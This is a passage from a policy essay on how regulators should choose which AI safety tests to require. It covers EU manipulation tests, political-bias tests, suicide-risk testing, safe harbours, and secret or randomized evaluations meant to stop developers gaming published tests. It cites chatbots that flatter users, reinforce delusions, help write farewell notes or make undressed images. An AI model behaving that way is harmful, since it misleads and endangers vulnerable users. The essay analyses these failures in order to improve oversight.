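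The mandate put manipulation back on a list of risks, but it isn't clear that it led to a test. The Code requires measurable tiers of capability for all four risks, but OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the others and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. The published framework is only a summary of what OpenAI prepared for the EU, so the full version could contain more, but a company with working tiers would be unlikely to say it was in the early stages.

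OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before it. The argument is reasonable for influence operations, where someone might use hundreds of accounts to make requests that each look harmless. It is less convincing for a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, because a developer can study that behavior before release.

Developers also had no agreed measure of manipulation to adopt. In August 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offered them sample wording for complying with the Code. For hacking, it suggested a threshold of a 50% success rate on problems that take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, it had a placeholder noting that somebody should define a measurable tier.

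Google DeepMind did considerably more. In September 2025 it announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had built a new suite of evaluations for this.

Google DeepMind (2026) described its method the following March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group used no AI, another talked to a model explicitly told to steer them, and the third talked to a model without that instruction. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. They assessed efficacy, meaning whether the model changed people's minds, and propensity, meaning how readily it used manipulative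 tactics.

This is a much better test than multiple-choice questions. Random assignment lets researchers compare people who talked to a model with similar people who didn't, and asking people to act guards against counting changes of opinion that appear only in survey answers. But study volunteers may be warier than someone confiding in a chatbot at home, and such an experiment can't easily reproduce months of conversation.

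It is harder to say whether the law caused DeepMind's work. Flynn and colleagues credit the company's earlier research on manipulation and don't mention a law. But Google had signed the Code, and the new threshold appeared less than two months after the EU's duties began. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company had also revised its framework in February 2025, and evidently saw no need for a manipulation threshold then. Most likely, the research came first and the Code helped turn it into a formal threshold.

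Neither company shows signs of having cut other tests to make room. OpenAI kept its three tracked categories, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, lists manipulation alongside weapons, hacking and automated AI research. But an experiment with human participants takes skilled researchers' time, and neither company publishes how its staff spend their time.

### Political neutrality

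In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applied to agencies, so it affected developers only through government contracts. OpenAI published a test of political bias that October, and Anthropic published one in November.

The order is a plausible cause, since both companies wanted federal customers. But people had been accusing chatbots of political bias for years, and a company that sells to the general public has its own reasons to check for it. The order may have done more to make the companies publish such tests than to make them start testing.

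Anthropic's test gave a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compared how well it handled them. This works well for catching a model that writes a full essay for one side and a cursory paragraph for the other. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that helps equally with a true claim and a false one gets a perfect score. The order demanded truthfulness as well as neutrality, so the test covers only half of what it required.

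Testing for political bias might also have replaced testing for other kinds of bias. A company under the political pressure that one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described could test whether its model treats Republicans and Democrats equally while paying less attention to how it treats Black and white users. The researchers' data end in September 2025, just before the political tests appeared, so they can't show whether this happened.

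A developer that publishes a test also may not go on to run it routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Their sections cover subjects as specific as a broken search tool, but none is devoted to political bias. OpenAI may still run the test and report it elsewhere.

### Suicide and self-harm

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law encourages testing but doesn't specify a test, so a company can have a protocol without measuring how well its model follows it. Judging the law's effect depends on whether companies started testing for these failures before or after it.

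| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues another chatbot company over her 14-year-old's suicide |
| Early 2025 | The California legislature begins considering SB 243 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and says it is working on better tests for mental and emotional distress; later that month, a family sues OpenAI over a teenager's suicide |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model |
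| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes results from the new tests |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; other states follow in October |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the tests as work the company had announced with GPT-5. If so, neither the family's lawsuit nor the signing of SB 243 started that work, and the states' lawsuits came far too late to explain it. The pending bill, the earlier lawsuit against another company, and the embarrassment over GPT-4o's flattery that spring could still have influenced OpenAI, and the family's lawsuit may have sped up the work. OpenAI's announcement mentions none of these.

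OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that the October update cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The company wrote the tests and decided what counted as undesirable, so an independent check is more informative. The research organization Transluce published one in August 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 imaginary users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviors it looked for.

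In these simulations, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36% and almost never endorsed suicide. The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases. It also had to test the older models through developers' interfaces rather than in the apps where people had used them. Even so, the improvement is large, and it came from more than one company. Better tests may have contributed, but so may better training and more capable models.

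Transluce found that most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated someone's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few would help write farewell notes.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes the related point that most tests in this area had focused on emergencies and left a gap in everything else, such as everyday stress or a difficult relationship. OpenAI had reason to emphasize this gap because its benchmark was meant to fill it. But the pattern makes sense, because suicides had led to lawsuits, a law and newspaper investigations, while getting slightly worse at dealing with ordinary problems doesn't attract that kind of attention.

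Mental health tests now seem to be routine at OpenAI. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI system card from 7 October, has sections on MentalHealthBench, on simulated users who try to draw out bad answers, and on users under 18. It also covers jailbreaks, hallucinations and several kinds of deception, so mental health tests haven't replaced tests for these. The table of contents doesn't show whether OpenAI now spends less on any of them.

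A product can go through all these tests and still be judged unsafe by outsiders. A day after OpenAI published that card, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found the chatbot failing in five key areas. The group campaigns for stricter protection of children and may hold products to a higher standard than OpenAI does. The two could also have tested different things, since a system card describes a model and teenagers use a finished app.

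### Laws, lawsuits and bad publicity

Bad publicity got the fastest response. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests within days of withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, though no law required them. Users could see the problem and post screenshots, and it was easy for OpenAI to fix. But public attention fades, perhaps before the company has kept its promise.

Lawsuits keep pressure on developers for longer and can reach failures that no legislature anticipated. A family can sue over a suicide even if no law lists suicide as a risk. But a lawsuit usually needs an identifiable victim and evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm, so it comes after somebody has been hurt. Lawsuits work poorly for voters whose views have been shifted by a chatbot, who may never know it happened. They also come too late for a catastrophe that a company ought to prevent the first time.

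A mandate changes testing most when it names a risk the developer would rather not test for. A developer that is already worried about a risk will probably test for it with or without a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with biological weapons. Large-scale manipulation, however, had produced no lawsuit or scandal comparable to the suicides. OpenAI had decided it didn't belong among the severe risks, but the EU's Code made the company list it.

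A developer also has the least reason to do a test well when a mandate makes it look somewhere new. Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation for its own purposes and ran experiments on people. OpenAI had just dropped the subject, and it responded to the same requirement in its published framework with a heading and a plan to monitor. Naming the risk was enough to change what OpenAI wrote, but a regulator that wanted a measurement would have had to ask for one more precisely or reject a framework without one.

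## How should a regulator choose what to require?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep a database of more than 1,000 AI risks. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites this database as a reason not to rely on fixed rules. No law could require a test for every risk, so a regulator has to choose which tests to require and decide what developers should do about the remaining risks.

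### Which failures belong on the list?

Severity is the obvious criterion, but requiring a test achieves little if nearly every developer already runs it, or if the test can't detect the failure. A rough way to combine these considerations is to estimate the harm a requirement would prevent as

H × q × (1 − a)

H is the harm the failure would otherwise cause, q is the share of that harm a test would prevent, and a is the share of developers who would run the test without a requirement. The numbers below are invented.

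| Failure | H | q | a | Harm the requirement prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, and most developers already test for it | 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 50 |
| Moderate, and hardly anyone tests for it | 100 | 60% | 10% | 54 |
| Severe, but no reliable test exists | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |

In this calculation, requiring a test for the moderate, neglected failure does slightly more good than requiring one for a failure ten times as bad. A full calculation would also subtract the cost of the test and the value of any useful testing it displaces.

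However, developers can change their minds. If competition led some to drop the first test, so that a fell from 90% to 50%, requiring it would prevent 250 units of harm instead of 50. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion shows that this can happen. A regulator may therefore want to require a test for a catastrophic risk even if every leading company already runs one. The requirement would guard against companies dropping the test later, and would cost them little while they still run it.

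Good tests exist for some AI risks but not for others. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found that cybersecurity tests were quite mature, while tests for harmful manipulation were still at an early stage.

Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* argues that even bad evaluations give some information, as long as people understand what the evaluators measured. Manheim also wants a clear rule for what a company does with the result, since information that changes nobody's behavior is worthless. The toxicity scores described earlier show the danger of training a model to improve a flawed score. If the only available test is weak, requiring developers to run it and publish the result is probably safer than setting a pass mark they will train towards.

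### Who makes the tests?

If a regulator lists only risks that have a valid test, whoever makes the tests influences what the law can require. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that build and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations. There is so little agreement on what makes a good evaluation that companies can choose the ones that suit them. A company could also help keep a risk off the list by never developing a test for it. The drafters of the EU's Code ran into a version of this problem when they favored risks that earlier work had shown how to assess.

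Abdu and Jacobs argue that people in other industries first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI the evaluations came first, and policymakers often treat them as agreed standards. Abdu and Jacobs want regulators to start with the standards instead, and to involve both experts in the harm and the people it affects. They don't expect this to remove the politics, since large companies have also influenced standards in other industries by funding the research behind them or pushing for complicated rules that keep competitors out.

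*From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives a reason to keep companies involved. Getting a model to show everything it can do takes skilled staff and inside knowledge of the model, which governments mostly lack. This is a good reason to let developers decide how to run a test, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what counts as failure. For example, clinicians can define what it means for a chatbot to encourage a delusion, as they did for Transluce's simulations, and engineers can then work out how to provoke that behavior.

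Governments can also make tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, for instance, is a free framework for running evaluations, including cybersecurity ones. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, including some for sycophancy. AI models wrote the questions in many of these sets, which can make the tests unreliable.

### How specific should a requirement be?

A rule that names a metric, such as New York City's impact ratio, is easy to enforce because an inspector can check the arithmetic. *From Principles to Rules* lists the usual advantages of specific rules: companies know what is required of them, and regulators spend less on enforcement. But companies tend to do only what the rule specifies, and the rule goes out of date.

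A specific rule can go out of date quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was obsolete in less than six years. The US Congress regulated digital copying of music on the assumption that every home would soon have a digital tape recorder, and the act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, which copied its files from a hard drive, the court ruled that the act didn't apply.

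As one remedy, the article suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text. That helps when the wording is ambiguous, but it might not have saved this act, because the judges followed its plain words even though they recognized that their ruling would gut the law.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which requires each company to look for the risks its own product poses, plan how to deal with them, monitor the results and keep records that an auditor can inspect. They cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan for preventing it, and that food poisoning fell after similar planning rules for food producers. These results are encouraging, but the studies measured harms that regulators already had in mind and don't show that planning led anyone to discover a new kind of hazard.

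Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies will comply only superficially unless somebody audits them. METR's (2025) sample wording for companies following the EU's Code includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". A developer could claim to have done this after one afternoon or six months, so an auditor would need to know how long the testers spent, what they tried and what they found.

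What a regulator should require depends partly on the product. Coglianese and Crum accept that a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same performance test as any other brakes, because brakes have a single function. Hiring software is closer to brakes than to a general chatbot, so New York City's decision to require a specific calculation was reasonable, though leaving out age and disability was a mistake.

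For frontier models, *From Principles to Rules* recommended in July 2024 that the law keep testing duties abstract for now, because the science was immature, and make reporting duties specific. But its criteria also favor more specific requirements when a company's interests diverge from the public's. These considerations conflict for manipulation, because the tests are immature but at least one major developer had decided the risk didn't belong on its list. As a compromise, a regulator could specify the type of evidence but not the test. For example, it could require a controlled experiment with human participants, as Google DeepMind ran, and leave the design to the developer. OpenAI's published plan to rely on monitoring would not have met that requirement.

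#### The cost to small companies

An open-ended duty takes up a large share of a small company's evaluator time. If a proper search takes 30 evaluator-days, it uses 3% of the time available to a developer with 1,000 evaluator-days, but 30% for a developer with 100. The Code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies. Vanschoren suggests reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

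The second condition matters because, as Vanschoren also notes, a model can be dangerous without being especially capable. Cheap apps that digitally undress people in photos are an example. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends more broadly that regulation target uses and impact, and rely only sparingly on technical proxies. One such proxy, the amount of computing used to train a model, is a convenient way to find the largest developers, but it is a poor guide to who might be affected by flattery, fake nude images or job rejections.

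### Combining a list with a search

A regulator can combine a list of specific requirements with an open-ended duty. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves, and require its developer to keep looking for other problems. The EU's Code already combines the two approaches, but the public can't see most of the results.

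A regulator could also usefully require developers to state publicly what they didn't test and why. European regulators already ask for something similar from companies that don't follow the Code. According to guidelines that METR quotes, those companies are expected to explain how they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information.

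The same approach could work for individual risks. An accurate entry for ChatGPT in April 2025 would have disclosed that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Writing that sentence might have prompted someone to run one. If not, the entry would at least have shown afterwards that the company had considered the risk and decided not to test for it.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a possible format, in which evaluation reports include their scope, justification, limitations and assumptions, who did the evaluation, and what access they had. Developers could add this information to the system cards they already publish. The template is designed for completed evaluations, so a regulator would have to extend it to cover evaluations that nobody ran.

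There are good objections to this. With more than 1,000 possible risks, lawyers could fill a hundred pages by repeating a stock answer. A regulator could prevent some of this by publishing a list of perhaps 30 candidate risks and requiring answers on those and any others that staff or outside researchers had raised or that had appeared in incident reports. Some answers would also help attackers, such as an admission that nobody had checked whether a model could help with a particular weapon. Developers should send those to the regulator privately.

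### Testing for side effects

A required test can make a product worse in ways the test doesn't measure, so it often needs a second metric. To choose one, a regulator can ask how a developer could most easily pass the required test. China, for example, limits refusals, which keeps developers from passing its content test by making a model refuse too many questions. Hiring software can get an impact ratio close to 1 by picking applicants at random, so a bias test should come with a check on whether the people the software picks do the job well. A chatbot can avoid flattery by contradicting everyone, so a sycophancy test should also measure how often the chatbot agrees with users who are right.

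The recitals in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourage methods that reduce the risk of biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine, but they don't set a metric for that usefulness.

Pairing metrics adds work, and developers can game the second metric too. It also deals only with side effects that somebody has foreseen. Few people would have guessed that reducing toxicity would make a model worse at African-American English. Reporting each result separately for different groups of users would catch some such surprises.

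#### Which groups should a bias test cover?

For bias, the simplest approach is to require tests for the groups that existing civil-rights law protects, as New York City's original bill did. A testing law that refers to civil-rights law also automatically covers any group that legislators protect later.

Sample size limits how many combinations of characteristics an audit can usefully test. New York City's audits already divide applicants into 14 combinations of sex and race. Splitting each by age (over or under 40) and by disability would give 56. The city's sample audit has about 2,600 applicants, an average of 46 per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer. A workable rule would require an impact ratio for every protected characteristic on its own, and for combinations only where there are enough people.

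Employers also often lack the demographic data these tests need. Coglianese and Crum warn that banning developers from using racial variables can backfire, because a model can still infer race from a postcode and the developer can't detect it without that data. The same applies to age and disability. A regulator that requires these tests has to let somebody collect the data, ideally an auditor who keeps it from the people making hiring decisions.

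### Keeping the list up to date

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. A fixed schedule lets companies plan, but AI can change a lot in two years, and a failure that appeared just after a review could go without a required test until the next one.

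Incidents can prompt a faster response. Under the Code, developers must take serious incidents into account and, where the results warrant it, assess the model more broadly or deeply. A regulator could go further and, after a serious incident at one company, require every similar company to test for the same failure. In the expert survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 70% and 91% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would reduce the risk, although the survey did not measure actual reductions.

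Incident triggers take effect only after somebody has been harmed and somebody has noticed. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them because of their age, so a regulator that waited for complaints could wait for years.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects to hasty lawmaking in general. It calls the belief that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong", and cites a warning that frightened legislators can take the law in dangerous directions. The EU's ban on undressing tools may be an example, since its wording might not cover many of the Grok images. But a test requirement is much easier to reverse than a product ban. A regulator could require an emergency test for a fixed period, such as 18 months, and let the requirement lapse unless the results justified keeping it. The British doctors' scheme suggests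 that developers may stop testing once a requirement lapses, so the regulator should check what happens afterwards.

Somebody also needs the power to make these changes. *From Principles to Rules* notes that legislation usually takes the longest to update and that voluntary standards can be slow too, especially when many parties have to agree. A regulator with rule-making power, such as New York State's Department of Financial Services, may be quicker. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should establish the means of making rules as well as the rules themselves, and discusses registers of frontier models as one example. A register would help because a regulator that adds a test has to know which developers should run it.

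A government might misuse this power by adding tests of political loyalty, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons and consult outsiders. A more ordinary danger is that nobody uses the power. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter found that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit. In car safety, IIHS does this work itself.

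### When it is cheaper not to look

A company that finds a failure and doesn't fix it may face a heavier penalty than one that never looked. A *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions, could change this, but its effect depends heavily on those conditions, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a company has a chatbot on the market, and there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a serious failure. If the company leaves the failure alone, it will pay $10 million in fines and compensation, or $30 million if a court learns that it knew about the failure. A test costs $0.1 million and always finds the failure if there is one. Dealing with the failure costs $12 million, of which $8 million is for repairs and compensation and $4 million is for fines covering the period before the repair. The table gives the company's expected cost under four legal rules, in millions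 of dollars.

| Legal rule | Doesn't test | Tests and fixes | Tests but doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the failure raises the penalty | **2.0** | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Knowing makes no difference | **2.0** | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| No fines if the company reports and fixes the failure | 2.0 | **1.7** | 6.1 |
| Not looking is punished as heavily as knowing | 6.0 | **2.5** | 6.1 |

Under the first rule, the company does best by not testing. The second rule, an unconditional safe harbour, doesn't lead the company to test either, and it makes ignoring a known failure much cheaper. This is the strongest version of the complaint that safe harbours excuse negligence.

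The third rule works better because the company has to report and fix the failure to avoid the fines. It still has to compensate the people it harmed, so the incentive to test doesn't come at their expense. The fourth rule needs no safe harbour, but it is fair only if a careful company would have thought to look for the failure. It suits age bias in hiring software, which critics had complained about for years. The third rule is more useful for failures nobody had imagined.

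Companies that disclose problems have little legal protection. The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may make companies less nervous about reporting, but it doesn't give them immunity. A safe harbour for New York City employers that publish a low impact ratio would need action by Congress or a federal agency, because a city can't waive federal discrimination claims.

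### Would these designs have caught past failures?

The table below applies three designs to age bias in hiring software, sycophancy in ChatGPT and Grok's images of undressed people. The fixed list is the one lawmakers or drafters adopted, or were about to adopt. The open-ended duty also requires the developer to state publicly what it didn't test. The answers are the author's judgement, not research findings.

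| Failure | Fixed list | List plus open-ended duty | Incident-triggered updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bias in hiring software | No. The city council's original bill would have covered age, but the final law didn't. | Probably. Age discrimination is illegal and well known, so an auditor would struggle to justify leaving it out. | Possibly. The lawsuit against Workday came before enforcement began, but a regulator might have waited for a verdict. |
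| Sycophancy in ChatGPT | No. None of the lists named it. | Possibly. OpenAI's staff had discussed it, but the company could have judged it too minor to test. | Not before the April 2025 update. Afterwards yes, though OpenAI promised a test within days anyway. |
| Undressed images from Grok | No. The Code's four specified risks don't include them. | Uncertain. xAI had signed a code with an open-ended duty, but without the public statement. | Possibly. Undressing apps had already caused harm, if incidents involving other companies' products counted. |

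The fixed lists fail in every row because these cases are all failures the lists left out. A fair test would also include failures that a list caught, but those rarely make the news. Lists are also better than the other designs at making a reluctant company address a risk it would rather ignore, as the Code did with OpenAI and manipulation.

Hindsight also makes the open-ended duty look more effective. Someone had described each of these problems before it became a scandal, so a conscientious search could have found it. The duty would probably have done less about Claude's false murder tip, which nobody seems to have foreseen.

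## Would hidden or changing tests keep the search broad?

A regulator could also keep part of a test secret. A developer that doesn't know which property an outside evaluator will check has a reason to work on every property that might come up. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. If IIHS had tossed a coin to decide which side of a car to crash, a manufacturer that strengthened only the driver's side would have risked failing half the time.

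### A random draw

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a game between an evaluator and a developer who each know only some of the tasks that matter. A task is anything that scores a model's performance, from one question to a whole benchmark. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and μ(f) is the weight society gives task f.

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate a score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well across all of F, weighted by μ, but can test only the tasks it knows.

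If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer picks the model with the highest score on that list, and other tasks don't affect the choice. Truong and colleagues prove that any incomplete list can lead the developer away from the model that is best for society. Suppose a model misses the top score but beats every other model on an unlisted task, and that task matters enough to outweigh the whole list. Society would be best off with this model, but the developer has no reason to build it. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that published lists usually fail. The loss may be small if work on the listed tasks also improves performance on the unlisted ones.

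Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer has to guess how likely each task is. To maximize its expected score, it maximizes the sum of p(f) × f(θ) over all tasks, where p(f) is the probability it gives task f and f(θ) is the model's score on that task. Every task the developer thinks might be drawn affects this sum, even one the evaluator has never thought of.

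Suppose the developer has 100 days to split between bias and sycophancy, e days on a property are worth √e, and the public cares equally about both. If the developer cares only about its score and the published test covers only bias, it spends all 100 days on bias, and the average value across the two properties is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If the list is secret and the developer sees a one-in-four chance of a sycophancy test, it maximizes 0.75√e1 + 0.25√e2. It then spends 90 days on bias and 10 on sycophancy, which raises the average value to 6.3. A 50/50 split would give the highest possible average, 7.1.

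Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much society loses compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, p)

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |μ(f) − p(f)| over all tasks. It measures how far the developer's guess is from society's priorities, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

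In the example, TV is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 and B is 10, so the limit is 10, although the actual loss is about 0.7. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25. It guarantees a good result only if the developer already has a fairly accurate idea of what matters.

The model is also about improving a system's performance, not searching for failures. But a developer that expected a surprise test for sycophancy would have good reason to run one itself first.

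### How repeated tests reveal the list

A score on one random task depends heavily on luck. Drawing k tasks instead of one divides the variance of the score by roughly k, but also shows the developer k tasks from the secret list. After t rounds the developer has seen m = kt tasks and can start to specialize in what the evaluator tends to ask.

Truong and colleagues calculate that the loss is at most 4Bm/(m + |F|) when a developer knows every task and starts with an accurate view of society's priorities. Here, |F| is the number of tasks that exist. The table shows this limit for 1,000 tasks.

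| Rounds of testing | Limit on the loss, 1 task per round | Limit on the loss, 10 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004B | 0.04B |
| 10 | 0.04B | 0.36B |
| 33 | 0.13B | 0.99B |
| 100 | 0.36B | None beyond B itself |

Once the evaluator has revealed more than a third of the existing tasks, the formula gives a number above B, which is uninformative. At ten tasks a month, the evaluator reaches that point in less than three years.

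The remedy is to keep changing what the test covers. New questions of the same kind aren't enough, because the developer is learning which kinds of question to expect. In the model, the evaluator looks for a neglected area after each round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards it. If ρ is 10%, the part of the limit due to the evaluator's original bias halves in about seven rounds. Some error remains because the evaluator finds gaps partly by chance.

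Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators look for gaps in their tests by using incident reports and auditing their own coverage. One version of their model relies on complaints and assumes that users encounter every task equally often and complain more about worse failures. This version describes hiring poorly, because complaints there are rare.

They tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills, which left it 90 tasks to use. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to spread across all eight skills.

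When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, no matter how many tasks were listed. When the evaluator used a secret random draw, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. A developer that knew fewer skills did worse.

Over 200 rounds, the losses kept growing if the evaluator never changed its test, but they peaked and then fell if it moved 10% or 20% of the weight each round. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which the paper describes as the default for many benchmarks.

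The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show how a real company would respond. The paper's formula for how many tasks to draw was also imprecise. In one case it gave about 12 per round when the best number in the simulation was 34, although a wide range worked almost as well.

Adding new kinds of tests is slow in practice. HELM, a well-known public test suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

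### Failures the developer hasn't imagined

A random draw can't make a developer prepare for a failure it has never thought of, because the developer gives that failure no probability. In Truong and colleagues' model, secrecy helps only with tasks the developer knows about, and tasks that neither side knows about stay neglected until somebody discovers them. Yet they recommend secrecy particularly for areas with many "unknown unknowns", such as AI safety.

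OpenAI might have checked for sycophancy, which its staff were already discussing, if it had expected a surprise test. But expecting one probably would not have prevented Claude's false murder tip, which nobody seems to have foreseen.

If a statute lets a regulator test for only four risks, the developer knows a fifth won't be tested and can ignore it, even if the questions are secret. Hiding the questions makes it harder to memorize answers, but it broadens the search only if the regulator can also choose the topics.

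### When is it better to announce the topic?

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to police catching speeding drivers. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers may slow down everywhere, or decide the risk of being caught is too small to slow down at all.

Suppose a regulator can test only one of ten properties and fines a company $10 million if it fails. If the regulator announces the property, any company that can prepare for it for less than $10 million will do so. If the regulator instead picks the property at random and keeps it secret, each property has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so neglecting one adds $1 million to the company's expected fine. A company that can prepare for each property for $0.5 million will prepare for all ten, while one that has to spend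 $2 million on each will prepare for none unless the fine rises above $20 million.

Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning hard exactly what will be tested, and being vaguer with more able students. For AI, this suggests publishing all the topics on small developers' tests but keeping some of the topics on the largest developers' tests secret.

A regulator could also concentrate its effort at unpredictable times. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) find in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that short bursts of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

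Ederer and colleagues study a worker who has two tasks and knows, unlike the employer, which is easier. Some workers prefer one task and some prefer the other, and the paper shows that no menu of simple, transparent pay schemes gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. If the employer instead decides at random which task to reward more, a worker who dislikes risk balances effort between the two as insurance.

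That insurance has a cost, because a risk-averse worker wants higher pay to accept the uncertainty. Transparent schemes do better if the worker has no private information or doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Secrecy does better in several other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance accurately.

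Some of these conditions hold for AI. Developers know better than a regulator which tests are cheap, and the public needs a model to be safe in several ways at once. But a rich company may not mind the risk of a modest fine. It would mind much more if a bad result could block a release. Many AI tests are also too inaccurate to meet the measurement condition.

### Fair notice

Companies can object that it is unfair to punish them for failing a test nobody described to them. American banks made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and influence how much capital they must hold. The Fed long kept parts of its models secret. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warning in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system"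 by taking risks the models measured badly.

Business groups sued the Fed in December 2024, claiming that this secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to seek public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

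中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) reports that the banks' trade groups decided in December to drop the case because the Fed now discloses its models' equations and variables before the test. So the lawsuit will probably end without a ruling on whether the secrecy was legal. An AI regulator should still expect a similar challenge, particularly if a secret test can lead to a fine.

Disclosure has risks too. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the American regulator of the government-sponsored mortgage companies had to publish its stress-test model in full. The tests never revealed the companies' huge shortage of capital before the financial crisis. Researchers cited in the article suggest that the disclosure requirement may have discouraged the regulator from updating its model.

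But secrecy can make companies too cautious. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they can't predict. An AI developer might similarly remove useful medical advice from a chatbot. Leitner and Williams find that the regulator can solve this problem by making the test easier, but may still do better by disclosing some of the model it uses for the test.

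One compromise is to base penalties on published standards and use surprise tests to find problems. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted in 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, similarly wants stress tests to be a flexible way to find weaknesses and get banks to correct them, instead of a way to set capital requirements. If a developer did badly on a surprise test, an AI regulator could require it to investigate and fix the problem, and fine it only if it refused. Developers would still have some reason to prepare, to avoid a costly investigation.

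### Noisy scores and leaked questions

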